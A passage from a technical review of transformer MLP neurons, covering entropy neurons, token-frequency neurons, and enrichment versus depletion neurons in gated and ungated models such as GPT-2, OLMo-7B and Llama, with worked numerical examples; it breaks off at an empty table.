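A better comparison would measure the total size of each high-kurtosis neuron's positive and negative activations separately, then use the skew to determine which total promotes tokens and which suppresses them. Adding these up by layer would show whether suppression outweighs promotion at the end of the network. The same calculation works for GPT-2, where negative activations would contribute very little. For OLMo, the GLUScope statistics already contain much of the necessary data.

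### Entropy neurons

Some late neurons change how confident a prediction is without favouring any particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of a GPT2-medium model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, but its effects on the logits had the lowest variance of any neuron. This is odd because training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with no effect should have lost them.

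This happens because the normalization before the unembedding matrix divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the residual stream has length 6 and three candidate tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 8, at right angles to the stream and in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The stream's length grows to 10, so normalization shrinks all the logits to 60% of what they were.

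| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 87.6% | 3 | 74.0% |
| Second | 3 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| Third | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.7% |

Gurnee and colleagues named neurons that make the prediction less certain without changing the ranking of candidate tokens "entropy neurons". When they fixed one such neuron's activation at increasing values, the length of the residual stream and the entropy rose much more than they did with 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. Another neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89) and lowers the entropy.

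Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They selected six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which have large weights but little direct effect on the logits. They set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens, then repeated this with the normalization factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, in some cases nearly all of it, so that part of their effect must come from normalization.

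They also applied a singular value decomposition to GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and in about the last dozen of the resulting directions, the matrix multiplies its input by almost zero. The six neurons write almost entirely into these directions. The model thus controls confidence with a small part of the space that it could have used to represent tokens.

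Entropy neurons also exist in gated models. Stolfo and colleagues report a distinct group in Llama 2 7B, using the 40 directions that its unembedding matrix weakens most. They report consistent results in Gemma 2B. They also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models and Phi-2, so the evidence covers GELU, SwiGLU and GEGLU. Gerstner and Schütze identified two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer.

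The sign problem does not affect this evidence. The size of a neuron's weights, the share of w_out that lies in the ignored directions and the effect of setting the neuron to its average all stay the same if both w_in and w_out reverse sign. The effect on confidence depends on the sign of the activation only when the residual stream already has a component in the direction that the neuron writes. The stream in the example above had no such component, so subtracting the vector would also have produced a length of 10. If the stream already contained that vector, adding it again would increase the length from 10 to about 17, while subtracting it would reduce the length to 6. A single gated neuron could therefore both raise and lower confidence, whereas GPT-2 uses a separate neuron for each effect.

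The detailed evidence on when entropy neurons act comes from GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues capped one neuron at its average activation and compared the loss on each token. Without the cap, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct and greatly reduces it when the model makes a confident but wrong prediction. In one text, the model assigned too high a probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

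They then gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model becomes very confident because it can use what came next the first time. Holding the same neuron at its average activation over the original 100 tokens reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been counteracting much of this confidence. Attention heads that continue repeated sequences appear to trigger the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads, its activation fell almost to its level before the repetition.

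These interventions show directly that some late neurons limit overconfidence, whereas the claim that suppression neurons do so is still only an interpretation. They do not show that every entropy neuron does this. Gurnee and colleagues saw cases in which higher activation of the neuron they studied lowered entropy, and the experiments with repeated text did not include a gated model.

### Token-frequency neurons

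When the context gives a model no information about the next token, its best prediction is to match how often each token occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move predictions toward or away from these frequencies. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training data and subtracted the average. A token-frequency neuron changes the logits roughly in proportion to the resulting values. If it adds 0.1 times each token's value to that token's logit, the logit of a token ten times as common as another rises by 0.23 relative to the other's.

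To identify such neurons in Pythia 410M, they set each neuron in the last layer to its average activation and measured the change in loss. They then restored the logits' original component along the frequency list and measured again. If this removed much of the effect, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. They selected five such neurons.

One of the five has output weights that suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, yet a higher activation unexpectedly brings the model's predictions closer to the actual token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Like the entropy neuron in GPT-2, this neuron makes correct predictions less confident and so increases the loss on them.

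Stolfo and colleagues report token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, all of which use GELU. They do not report any in Llama 2 or Gemma, where they did find entropy neurons. They may not have looked for token-frequency neurons in those models, because the method requires the token frequencies of the training data. Researchers could run the same test on OLMo-7B, a gated model whose training data are public, and measure the effects of positive and negative activations separately.

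## Neurons that add to or remove the direction they read

A neuron can also weaken the direction that it reads from the residual stream, whether or not that direction corresponds to a token. This is the third operation that papers call suppression. It depends on the angle between the neuron's input and output weights, which their cosine measures:

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (‖w_in‖ · ‖w_out‖)

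Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. An enrichment neuron has a clearly positive cosine and a depletion neuron a clearly negative one.

Suppose a neuron has input weights w_in = (1, 0) and output weights w_out = (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. The neuron reads the first coordinate of the residual stream. With an activation of 1, it lowers that coordinate by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.8. Even a neuron with a strongly negative cosine can therefore write mostly in a direction orthogonal to the one it reads.

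The cosine between two random vectors of d numbers is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That standard deviation is 0.016 for OLMo-7B, where d is 4,096, and 0.031 for GPT2-medium, where d is 1,024. So a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero in OLMo-7B but only about three in GPT2-medium.

The arbitrary sign of a gated neuron does not affect the cosine between w_in and w_out, because reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged. Researchers can therefore compute this cosine for any model without running text. However, the same cosine does not represent the same operation in the two designs.

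### What a negative cosine does in each design

Let r be the neuron's reading along w_in, and let k be −(w_in · w_out), which is positive for a depletion neuron. Leave out normalization and biases for now. After the neuron has written to the residual stream, the reading along w_in is

ungated: r − k · σ(r)

gated: r − k · Swish(g) · r = r · (1 − k · Swish(g))

where g is the gate reading. With ReLU, a positive reading shrinks to (1 − k) times its size and a negative one stays as it was. GELU behaves almost the same way, because GELU(r) is r · Φ(r) and the factor is therefore 1 − k · Φ(r). In a gated neuron the factor depends on g and not on the sign of r, so positive and negative readings shrink equally. The table gives examples for k = 0.25.

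| Neuron | Factor | A reading of 3 becomes | A reading of −3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated, ReLU | 1 − k if r is positive, otherwise 1 | 2.25 | −3 |
| Ungated, GELU | 1 − k · Φ(r) | 2.25 | −3.00 |
| Gated, gate reading 2 | 1 − k · Swish(2) = 0.56 | 1.68 | −1.68 |
| Gated, gate reading −1 | 1 − k · Swish(−1) = 1.07 | 3.20 | −3.20 |
| Gated, w_gate equal to w_in | 1 − k · Swish(r) | 0.86 | −3.11 |

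A gated depletion neuron slightly strengthens the direction when its gate reading is negative. In this example, a gate reading above about 4.1 makes the factor negative, so the neuron reverses the direction instead of just weakening it.

The neuron type in the last row is the closest gated counterpart of an ungated neuron, because the same direction opens the gate and supplies the reading. Like an ungated neuron, it acts mainly when the reading has one sign, but its effect grows roughly with the square of the reading.

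Normalization changes the strength of the effect. The neuron reads the residual stream after division by a number s but writes to the undivided stream, so k becomes k/s in the formulas. Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, the same weights remove a smaller share of a direction in a late layer than in an early one.

Biases matter more for the comparison. A GPT-2 neuron adds a constant b to its reading before applying GELU, whereas Llama and OLMo neurons have no such constant. Suppose a ReLU neuron has k = 0.25 and b = 4. It is active whenever r is above −4, and there the new reading is

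r − k · (r + b) = (1 − k) · r − k · b

Readings of 3 and −3 become 1.25 and −3.25. The distance between them shrinks from 6 to 4.5, and a constant shift of −1 moves their midpoint from 0 to −1. An ungated neuron that is active on nearly every token can therefore compress both positive and negative readings of a direction, much like a gated neuron whose gate is always open. But it can't vary the strength of the compression from token to token.

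### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) sort gated neurons by two cosines, cos(w_in, w_out) and cos(w_gate, w_out). They ignore the sign of the second because reversing both w_in and w_out would flip it. A threshold of 0.5 on each cosine gives six classes. The table includes one OLMo-7B neuron per class, named after the token it affects.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Example | Its two cosines |
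|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | "review" | 0.71, 0.50 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | "well" | 0.60, 0.41 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | "when" | −0.42, 0.58 |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | "there" | 0.07, −0.41 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | "these" | −0.58, −0.50 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | "again" | −0.85, 0.72 |

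In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction from the one the neuron changes. The gate sets how strongly the neuron acts, as in the third and fourth rows of the earlier table. In the unconditional classes, all three vectors lie roughly along one line.

A proportional change neuron adds to or subtracts from its gate direction, depending on the sign of the input reading. One example in layer 25 activates on "Paris". All three of its vectors relate to cities, and the opposite of its output weights relates to places that are not cities, such as national governments. If the gate opens but the input reading is negative, the neuron pushes the representation away from the city, which would make sense in a text where "Paris" means the French government.

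The classes have sharp boundaries, but the neurons near them are not very different. The "review" neuron (number 4737 in layer 28) counts as enrichment because its cos(w_gate, w_out) is 0.505, while the "well" neuron (number 9766 in the same layer) has 0.412 and counts as conditional enrichment. Both respond when their token is already a candidate for the next position, and both promote it further. The "these" neuron, at −0.4992, just misses the −0.5 cutoff for unconditional depletion.

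In a model the size of OLMo-7B, the cosine threshold of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from chance, so no neuron gets into an enrichment or depletion class by accident. But a neuron with a cosine of −0.4 is classed as orthogonal output, although it clearly writes against the direction it reads. Gerstner and Schütze plotted the two cosines for every neuron and found no cluster around zero. Many "orthogonal" neurons belong to clusters centred above or below it. The class counts therefore depend on the threshold, and the full distribution of cosines is a safer basis for comparing layers.

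Very few neurons have a cosine near 1 or −1. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length of w_out lies along w_in, and the rest is at right angles to it. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that enrichment neurons add new but related information, such as "Dublin" when the input contains "Ireland", more often than they amplify what is already there.

### Enrichment early and depletion late in gated models

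Gerstner and Schütze took the median of cos(w_in, w_out) over all neurons in each layer. This median follows the same overall pattern in all 12 gated models of the 2025 comparison. It is positive and highest in the early-middle layers, and it falls below zero towards the end of the network.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons belong to a class other than orthogonal output, rising to about 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of that 25% are conditional enrichment neurons, so this class makes up at least a fifth of the model's neurons. In the late layers, fewer neurons pass the threshold, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. A distinct group close to the depletion class appears in layers 25 to 27, the last three.

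A negative median means that more than half the neurons in a layer have a negative cosine, but it doesn't mean that many of them are depletion neurons. OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer. If their cosines were random, the median would vary by only about 0.0002, so even a median of −0.01 would be well beyond chance. Yet the typical neuron in that layer would add or remove very little of the direction it reads. Strong depletion is rare. Across OLMo-7B, 3.8% of neurons are in the two depletion classes, compared with 34.8% in the two enrichment classes.

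The models also differ in ways that the median hides:

- In Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, and a second wave of about 25% per layer follows around layers 11 to 17 of 32.
- The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons from the first layer on, while in most other models they become common later.
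- OLMo-1B has 1,418 conditional depletion neurons in layer 9 of 16, which is 17% of that layer. Strong depletion in this model thus peaks shortly after the middle and not at the end.

Gerstner and Schütze connect the early enrichment neurons with factual recall. Geva and colleagues had found that, in roughly the same layers, models enrich the representation of a subject with related concepts before retrieving a fact about it. Gerstner and Schütze link late depletion to the last proposed stage of inference, in which the model removes information that is no longer needed for the prediction. Both links rest on the timing and on a few neurons with suitable weights. The timing alone is weak evidence, because attention heads and many other neurons are also active in the same layers.

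### Opposed weights in GPT-2

Gerstner and Schütze interpret the opposed weights that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 as the reverse of their own result. In their view, depletion neurons are in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of gated models.

The original finding about the first quarter of the network is narrower, covering only neurons that are active on most tokens. Opposed neurons that are rarely active could sit elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues plot the cosine by layer for one GPT2-medium model, separating universal neurons from the others, but they do not report how many neurons in each layer are opposed. They also say that they do not fully understand the whole observation.

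The cosines in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M stay between about −0.8 and 0.8. Like gated neurons, GPT-2 neurons almost never write exactly the direction they read or its exact opposite.

Kearney's (2023) MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, gives independent evidence on GPT-2. To find neurons that pass information to one another, Kearney compared the output weights of every neuron in GPT2-medium with the input weights of every neuron in the network, and did the same for GPT-J, an ungated model from EleutherAI. In most layers, the output weights best matched input weights in the same layer, rather than those in the next few layers as Kearney had expected, and many neurons matched themselves. Kearney called neurons that write along their own reading direction "preserve" neurons and those that write against it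 "erase" neurons, which correspond to enrichment and depletion.

The thesis proposes a reason for each type of neuron. The residual stream has no room for the results of all the tens of thousands of computations a model performs, so erase neurons remove information that later layers no longer need. The directions for different features also overlap, so writing one feature disturbs others. Preserve neurons would protect a feature from this noise by strengthening it.

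Kearney then examined a few neurons of each type on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The neurons all came from layer 1, the second of GPT2-medium's 24 layers. Kearney first compared the residual stream's values along a neuron's input weights before the layer with its values after adding only that neuron's output. Erase neurons reduced the spread of the values and moved them closer to zero, while preserve neurons spread them out, often around two separate peaks, as one would expect if the direction stands for a feature that is either present or absent.

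For the second comparison, Kearney removed the neuron and measured how strongly the whole MLP layer's output along the same direction correlated with the original reading. Removing an erase neuron raised the correlation substantially, while removing a preserve neuron eliminated it or turned it negative.

These results show that a single neuron can dominate its layer's effect on one direction. It is less certain whether the information disappears. In the thesis's formula, the MLP layer's output does not include the residual stream to which it is added. If the plots follow that formula, a correlation near zero means that the layer as a whole does not change the direction, and the erase neuron is offsetting other neurons that would have strengthened it. Kearney also did not measure any effect on the model's predictions.

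### How far the reversal holds

The thesis supports early depletion in GPT-2 but complicates the contrast with gated models. In GPT2-medium, layer 1 seemed to have the highest share of both erase and preserve neurons, so the model appears to enrich and deplete in the same early layer, whereas the gated models mostly enrich there. Kearney reports that GPT-J has both kinds of neurons but doesn't say where they are most common.

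The pieces of evidence also cover different sets of neurons.

| Models | Neurons covered | Where opposed weights are common |
|---|---|---|
| 12 gated models | All neurons, by median | Last layers |
| OLMo-1B | Conditional depletion (cosine below −0.5) | Peak in layer 9 of 16 |
| GPT2-small, GPT2-medium, Pythia-160M | Neurons active on most tokens | First quarter |
| GPT2-medium, in Kearney's thesis | Neurons with closely aligned weights, without counts | Layer 1, together with enrichment |

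A layer's median cosine doesn't show whether a few of its neurons are strongly depleting. If 5% of the neurons in an early layer had a cosine of −0.7 and the other 95% were slightly positive, the median would be positive and the layer would count as enriching, even if it had more strongly depleting neurons than any other layer. The GPT-2 result could be about such a minority.

The early-middle layers of gated models have many conditional enrichment neurons, and the published work on GPT-2 describes nothing similar. The late shift towards negative cosines in gated models is also well supported, since it recurs in 12 models from several developers. It is unclear whether GPT-2 lacks these two patterns or whether the published summaries of its weights don't show them.

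The direct comparison would take little compute, since calculating the cosines took Gerstner and Schütze less than a minute per model on a single GPU. Applying the same medians and threshold to OPT, GPT-2 and Pythia would show whether the order of enrichment and depletion is reversed. The ungated models would have only three classes because they have no separate gate vector. The fair counterpart of a depleting GPT-2 neuron would then be a gated neuron in the unconditional depletion class, which contains just 0.24% of OLMo-7B's neurons. The conditional class is much larger, but its neurons perform a different operation from GPT-2's depleting neurons, except for those that are nearly always active.

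### Depletion neurons and next-token suppression in OLMo-7B

Depletion neurons and suppression neurons both lower something, so the two groups might overlap. Gerstner and Schütze checked this by sorting all 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B both by their own six classes and by the roles that output weights define. In the table, each class includes neurons that they list separately as atypical, whose two reading vectors are not related as the ideal case implies.

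| Class | All neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 62 | 0 | 179 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 136 | 206 | 155 |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 | 516 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 87 | 1 | 37 |
| Depletion | 847 | 187 | 0 | 112 |

Only one of the 410 suppression neurons is in a depletion class. If prediction and suppression neurons were spread over the classes in the same proportions, the two depletion classes would contain about 65 suppression neurons.

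This result describes how the weights are arranged. It does not show that depletion neurons never suppress tokens, because the role labels depend on an estimated sign. If w_in and w_out are both reversed where necessary so that w_out points towards the neuron's tokens, then w_in points away from those tokens in a depletion neuron. The estimate labels the neuron as prediction if w_gate leans towards w_in and as suppression if it leans the other way. In 274 of the 275 cases, w_gate leans towards w_in. Based on the weights, such a neuron should respond mostly when the residual stream points away from the token, and it should then add the token back.

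The "these" neuron, for example, has input weights that point away from "these", and its gate opens for words such as "today" and "nowadays". It activates most strongly at the end of a sentence about social media tools that come and go, where the text could well continue with "these days", and it promotes "these". It meets the definition of a depletion neuron, but it depletes the opposite of "these".

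The "again" neuron, for which the estimate was wrong, has the same arrangement of weights. Its two reading vectors are much more closely aligned, so the estimate should have been more reliable for it than for most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze expected its two readings to have the same sign most of the time, but with GLUScope they found that a positive gate reading often came with a negative input reading, including in the strong activations that suppress "again".

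The behavior of both neurons follows from the formula for the gated design. While the gate is open, a depletion neuron shrinks the reading along w_in, whether that reading is positive or negative. It lowers a token's score if the residual stream points towards that token and raises the score if the stream points away. A gated depletion neuron can therefore suppress a token in one text and promote it in another, while still shrinking the reading in both. Its weights alone do not determine which it does more often.

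Depletion overlaps no more closely with the first sense of suppression, in which a neuron lowers the score of the token that triggers it. The late "YouTube" neuron in OLMo-7B responds to "YouTube" and lowers its score, yet it belongs to the orthogonal output class. Suppose a neuron's input weights have a cosine of 0.3 with a token's vector, its output weights have a cosine of −0.3 with the same vector, and the two sets of weights are otherwise unrelated. Then cos(w_in, w_out) is only −0.09. The token may be at the top of one vocabulary projection and at the bottom of the other, but it accounts for a small part of each weight vector. OPT's early token detectors could be like this, so finding them in early layers is little evidence of where OPT has depletion neurons.

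Depletion neurons are still unusual in what they write. About 35% of unconditional depletion neurons are prediction or partition neurons, compared with 0.7% of all neurons in the model. Both of OLMo-7B's entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence, are conditional depletion neurons.

Others seem to act on attention. Attention heads often attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which contributes little to their output. In GPT2-medium, the median head writes a vector 19.4 times shorter for this marker than for an average token, so attending to it practically switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that control how much a head attends to the marker. When they deleted the positive activations of one such neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and wrote a longer vector. OLMo-7B has 21 neurons whose weights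 suggest the same function, and 17 of them are in the unconditional depletion class. One of these, in layer 30, appears to switch off 15 heads in the next layer. As with suppression, Gerstner and Schütze had to estimate the sign, so some of these neurons may switch heads on instead.

### Testing the classes by ablation

Cosines show what a neuron would do to the direction it reads, but not how much the model's performance depends on that neuron. To measure that, researchers have to remove (ablate) neurons of each class and compare the damage. The 2025 paper proposes such experiments for enrichment and depletion neurons but does not contain any. In their description of GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze cite a later version, then an anonymous submission, titled *Weakening neurons: a newly discovered read-write functionality in transformers with outsize influence*. The new title replaces "depletion"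 with "weakening", and "outsize influence" suggests that the revision measures effects on the model, though the GLUScope paper gives no such measurements.

Setting whole neurons to zero would not be enough to test the explanation. Since most of a typical neuron's output is at right angles to what it reads, the damage could come from losing that part. A more specific intervention would remove only the component of w_out that lies along w_in:

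w_out − [(w_out · w_in) / ‖w_in‖²] · w_in

In the example at the start of this section, w_out would change from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The neuron would still respond to the same inputs and write the same new information, but it would no longer weaken the direction it reads. As a control, researchers could change w_out by the same amount in a random direction. If depletion removes information that the model no longer needs, setting the −0.6 to 0 should leave more of that information in the residual stream and harm predictions more than the control does. The same procedure works for GPT-2, so it would also show whether early depletion there matters as much as late depletion in gated models.

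## Why weight-based and activation-based analyses can disagree

The OPT study identified token detectors from recorded activations, while Gerstner and Schütze sorted gated neurons by their weights alone. If two such studies find suppression at different depths, the models may differ, but the methods may also measure different things. The two kinds of analysis can disagree even about a single neuron.

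### What weights and activations show

A weight-based analysis covers every neuron in a model, and Gerstner and Schütze's took less than a minute per model. However, weights don't show which inputs occur. A ReLU neuron that never responds still has a cosine between its input and output weights. This would matter in OPT-66B, where more than 70% of the neurons in some layers are dead. The median cosine of such a layer would mostly describe neurons that do nothing, so a weight-based comparison with gated models should exclude dead neurons.

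Another obstacle, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, is that a neuron usually contributes to several features, and the context determines which ones. The weights are the same in every context, so they can't show which contribution matters in a given text.

Activations show how the model uses a neuron on real text, but they take longer to collect. Gerstner and Schütze needed about 25 hours on one GPU to find the strongest activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens. The results also depend on the sample. Their sample came from Dolma, which is almost entirely English and program code, so a neuron that responds only to Japanese would look inactive.

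Recorded activations don't show what a neuron writes to the residual stream, so the OPT study also needed output weights. Gurnee and colleagues needed activations to observe that suppression neurons are especially active before the tokens they suppress, because output weights don't show when a neuron is active.

### A detector with a cosine of zero

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vector (1, 1)/√2 represents a token, both as input and as a candidate for the next token. A ReLU neuron has input weights w_in = (1, 0) and output weights w_out = (0, −1). When the model reads the token, the neuron's activation is 0.71, so it writes (0, −0.71), which lowers the token's score by 0.5. The neuron responds to the token and suppresses it, but the cosine between its input and output weights is 0, so that measure shows no depletion.

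Other neurons can have a cosine that points the wrong way.

| Token | w_in | w_out | cos(w_in, w_out) | Change in the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.95) | (−0.3, 0.95) | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.95) | (0.3, −0.95) | −0.82 | +0.09 |

The neuron with a cosine of 0.82 is an enrichment neuron that suppresses its trigger token, and the one with −0.82 is a depletion neuron that promotes its own trigger token. In both neurons, the trigger token makes up only a small part of each weight vector, and the rest determines the cosine.

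In general, let a be the cosine between w_in and the token's vector, and b the cosine between w_out and that vector. Then cos(w_in, w_out) can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a neuron's input weights have a positive cosine a with a token's direction, and its output weights have a negative cosine b with the same direction. The cosine between the input and output weights is guaranteed to be negative only if a² + b² is greater than 1. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.8, it is at most −0.28. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.3, it can be anything from −1 to 0.82.

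So OPT's detectors are not necessarily depletion neurons. Computing the cosine for the 5,351 detectors in OPT-66B would show how much the two groups overlap.

### Two orthogonal readings of one concept

Gerstner and Schütze often found that a gated neuron's w_gate and w_in correspond to the same concept, which they call double checking, even though the two vectors are nearly orthogonal in most gated neurons. Near-orthogonality suggests that the vectors read unrelated things, but two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1).

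For example, the two reading vectors of the "there" neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, w_gate and w_in, have a cosine of only −0.03, yet "here" is among the top tokens for both. The top tokens also include "therein" for w_gate and "in" for w_in. Both vectors seem to detect when the text is about to name a place, and the neuron activates most strongly after "here or".

In a model with thousands of dimensions, even a small overlap with a concept can be meaningful. If both reading vectors have a cosine of 0.2 with the vector for "here", each overlap is almost 13 standard deviations from chance in OLMo-7B. But this shared component adds only 0.04 to the cosine between the two reading vectors, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

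Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If w_gate and w_in are both (1, 0), the neuron has a strong positive activation whenever the first coordinate of the residual stream is clearly positive, which is true for about half of all directions. If w_in is (0, 1) instead, both coordinates must be positive, which is true for only a quarter. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this selectivity may explain why conditional neurons, whose gate reads a different direction from the one they change, are much more common than unconditional ones.

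An ungated neuron has only one reading vector, but its bias, a constant added to the reading, can make it more selective. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia usually have a large negative bias, which keeps them inactive unless the reading is high. A comparison based on cosines alone leaves out the bias.

Double checking also makes the distinction between conditional and unconditional neurons less clear. A conditional depletion neuron whose two reading vectors both match one concept may act on that concept much as an ungated depletion neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze observed such similarities in their case studies, though they hand-picked these neurons from the last few layers.

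### Embedding or unembedding

Researchers can project a weight vector onto tokens using either the unembedding vectors, which score the next token, or the embedding vectors, which represent the token just read. These are the same vectors in tied models, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2, but can point in different directions in untied models, such as Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B.

Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0) and the unembedding vector (0, 1), and a neuron writes (−1, 1). The neuron removes the token if we project its output onto the embedding (dot product −1), but promotes the token if we project onto the unembedding vector (dot product 1). Both descriptions can be correct, because the neuron removes information about the current token while making the model more likely to predict that token again.

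The choice between the embedding and unembedding matrices changes how some early neurons in OLMo-7B look. One neuron in layer 4 activates on "Egypt". With the unembedding matrix, it appears to predict "ian", as in "Egyptian", but with the embeddings, all three of its weight vectors correspond to Egypt. For the "Ireland" neuron in the same layer, "Ireland" is a top token for all three vectors with the embeddings. The result is less clear with the unembedding matrix, where "UK" and "London" are opposite the neuron's output weights. Gerstner and Schütze used embeddings for only some of their examples and describe most of these analyses as quick checks.

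Embeddings are the natural choice for early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the current token, and unembedding vectors are the natural choice for late layers. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) took this into account when they chose which layers to study in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They used the unembedding matrix for layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but only for layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices.

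A search for OPT-like detectors in an untied gated model therefore needs two tests. One uses the trigger token's unembedding vector to check whether the neuron lowers that token's score as the next token. The other uses the token's embedding, at least in the first layers, to check whether the neuron removes information about the current token. In a tied model, one calculation covers both, so it is easy to miss that these are separate claims.

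### The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B

Neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows how misleading a gated neuron's weights can be. The two papers by Gerstner and Schütze describe it with opposite signs because one reverses both w_in and w_out. This reversal doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, but it changes most of the numbers used to describe it.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
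| w_gate resembles | minus "again" | minus "again" |
| w_in resembles | "again" | minus "again" |
| w_out resembles | minus "again" | "again" |
| cos(w_gate, w_in) | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| cos(w_gate, w_out) | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| cos(w_in, w_out) | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Most extreme activations | 5.12 and −3.48 | −5.12 and 3.48 |

(The 2026 paper doesn't list the cosines; they follow from the reversal.) The rest of this discussion uses the 2026 signs.

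Since w_gate and w_in are so similar, the gate reading and the input reading should usually have the same sign. If the residual stream were equally likely to point in any direction, two readings with a cosine of c would have the same sign with probability

1 − arccos(c)/π

For c = 0.72 this is about 75%. But when Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on text, 67.7% of cases had a positive gate reading and a negative input reading, so same-sign cases make up at most 32.3%.

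| Gate reading | Input reading | Share of cases | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers its score | The next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | raises its score slightly | "again" is correct or plausible, for example after "once" |
| positive | positive | } 15.0% together | raises its score | No obvious pattern |
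| negative | positive | } | lowers its score slightly | No obvious pattern |

A likely reason for the mismatch is that the residual stream is not centred on zero. Suppose the gate reading averages 1 and the input reading averages −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two readings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.72, the gate reading is positive and the input reading negative in 68% of cases. Both are negative in 16% of cases and positive in another 16%. These averages are invented, but they nearly reproduce the observed shares. Researchers could check this explanation against the GLUScope data, which contain the averages for each sign combination.

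The cosine measures how two readings tend to vary together, but not their averages. A shifted average would change how often an ungated neuron is active, whereas in this gated neuron the average determines whether the neuron usually subtracts "again" or adds it.

Cases where both readings are negative are the easiest to interpret. Both reading vectors point away from "again", so two negative readings mean that the residual stream already points towards it. The resulting small positive activation adds a little more "again". A depletion neuron therefore strengthens the token in exactly the contexts where the token fits.

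The weights show which token is involved but are misleading about the usual signs. For the activation evidence, Gerstner and Schütze looked at only 16 examples per list, so the link to "again" holds for the strongest doubly negative cases but may not hold for all 17.34%.

In the 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggested an explanation for the cases in which both readings are positive. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so an unrelated concept can accidentally push the residual stream towards "minus again". The neuron would then cancel this effect. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

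### How closed gates can reverse enrichment

The sign of the gate reading can also change what a neuron does to the direction it reads. Oh and colleagues measured this by combining weights with activations. They calculated how a neuron's activation responds to a small change in the residual stream, averaged this response over a text sample, and took its dot product with w_out. A negative result means the neuron, on average, counteracts changes in what it reads.

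For an ungated neuron, leaving out normalization, the response is

σ′(r) · w_in

where r is the reading after adding the bias and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Averaged over text, this slope is positive for nearly every neuron, so the result has the same sign as w_in · w_out. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, the two signs agreed for 96 to 99% of neurons. For ungated models, then, weights are a good guide to whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads.

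For a SwiGLU neuron with gate reading g and input reading r, the response is

Swish(g) · w_in + Swish′(g) · r · w_gate

The factor in front of w_in is now Swish(g) itself, which is negative whenever the gate reading g is negative. Suppose w_in · w_out is 0.5 and w_gate is orthogonal to w_out. Judged by its weights, this neuron strengthens its input along w_in. But if g is 2 on some tokens and −1 on all others, the neuron's average effect depends on how often g is 2.

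| Share of tokens with an open gate | Average of Swish(g) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
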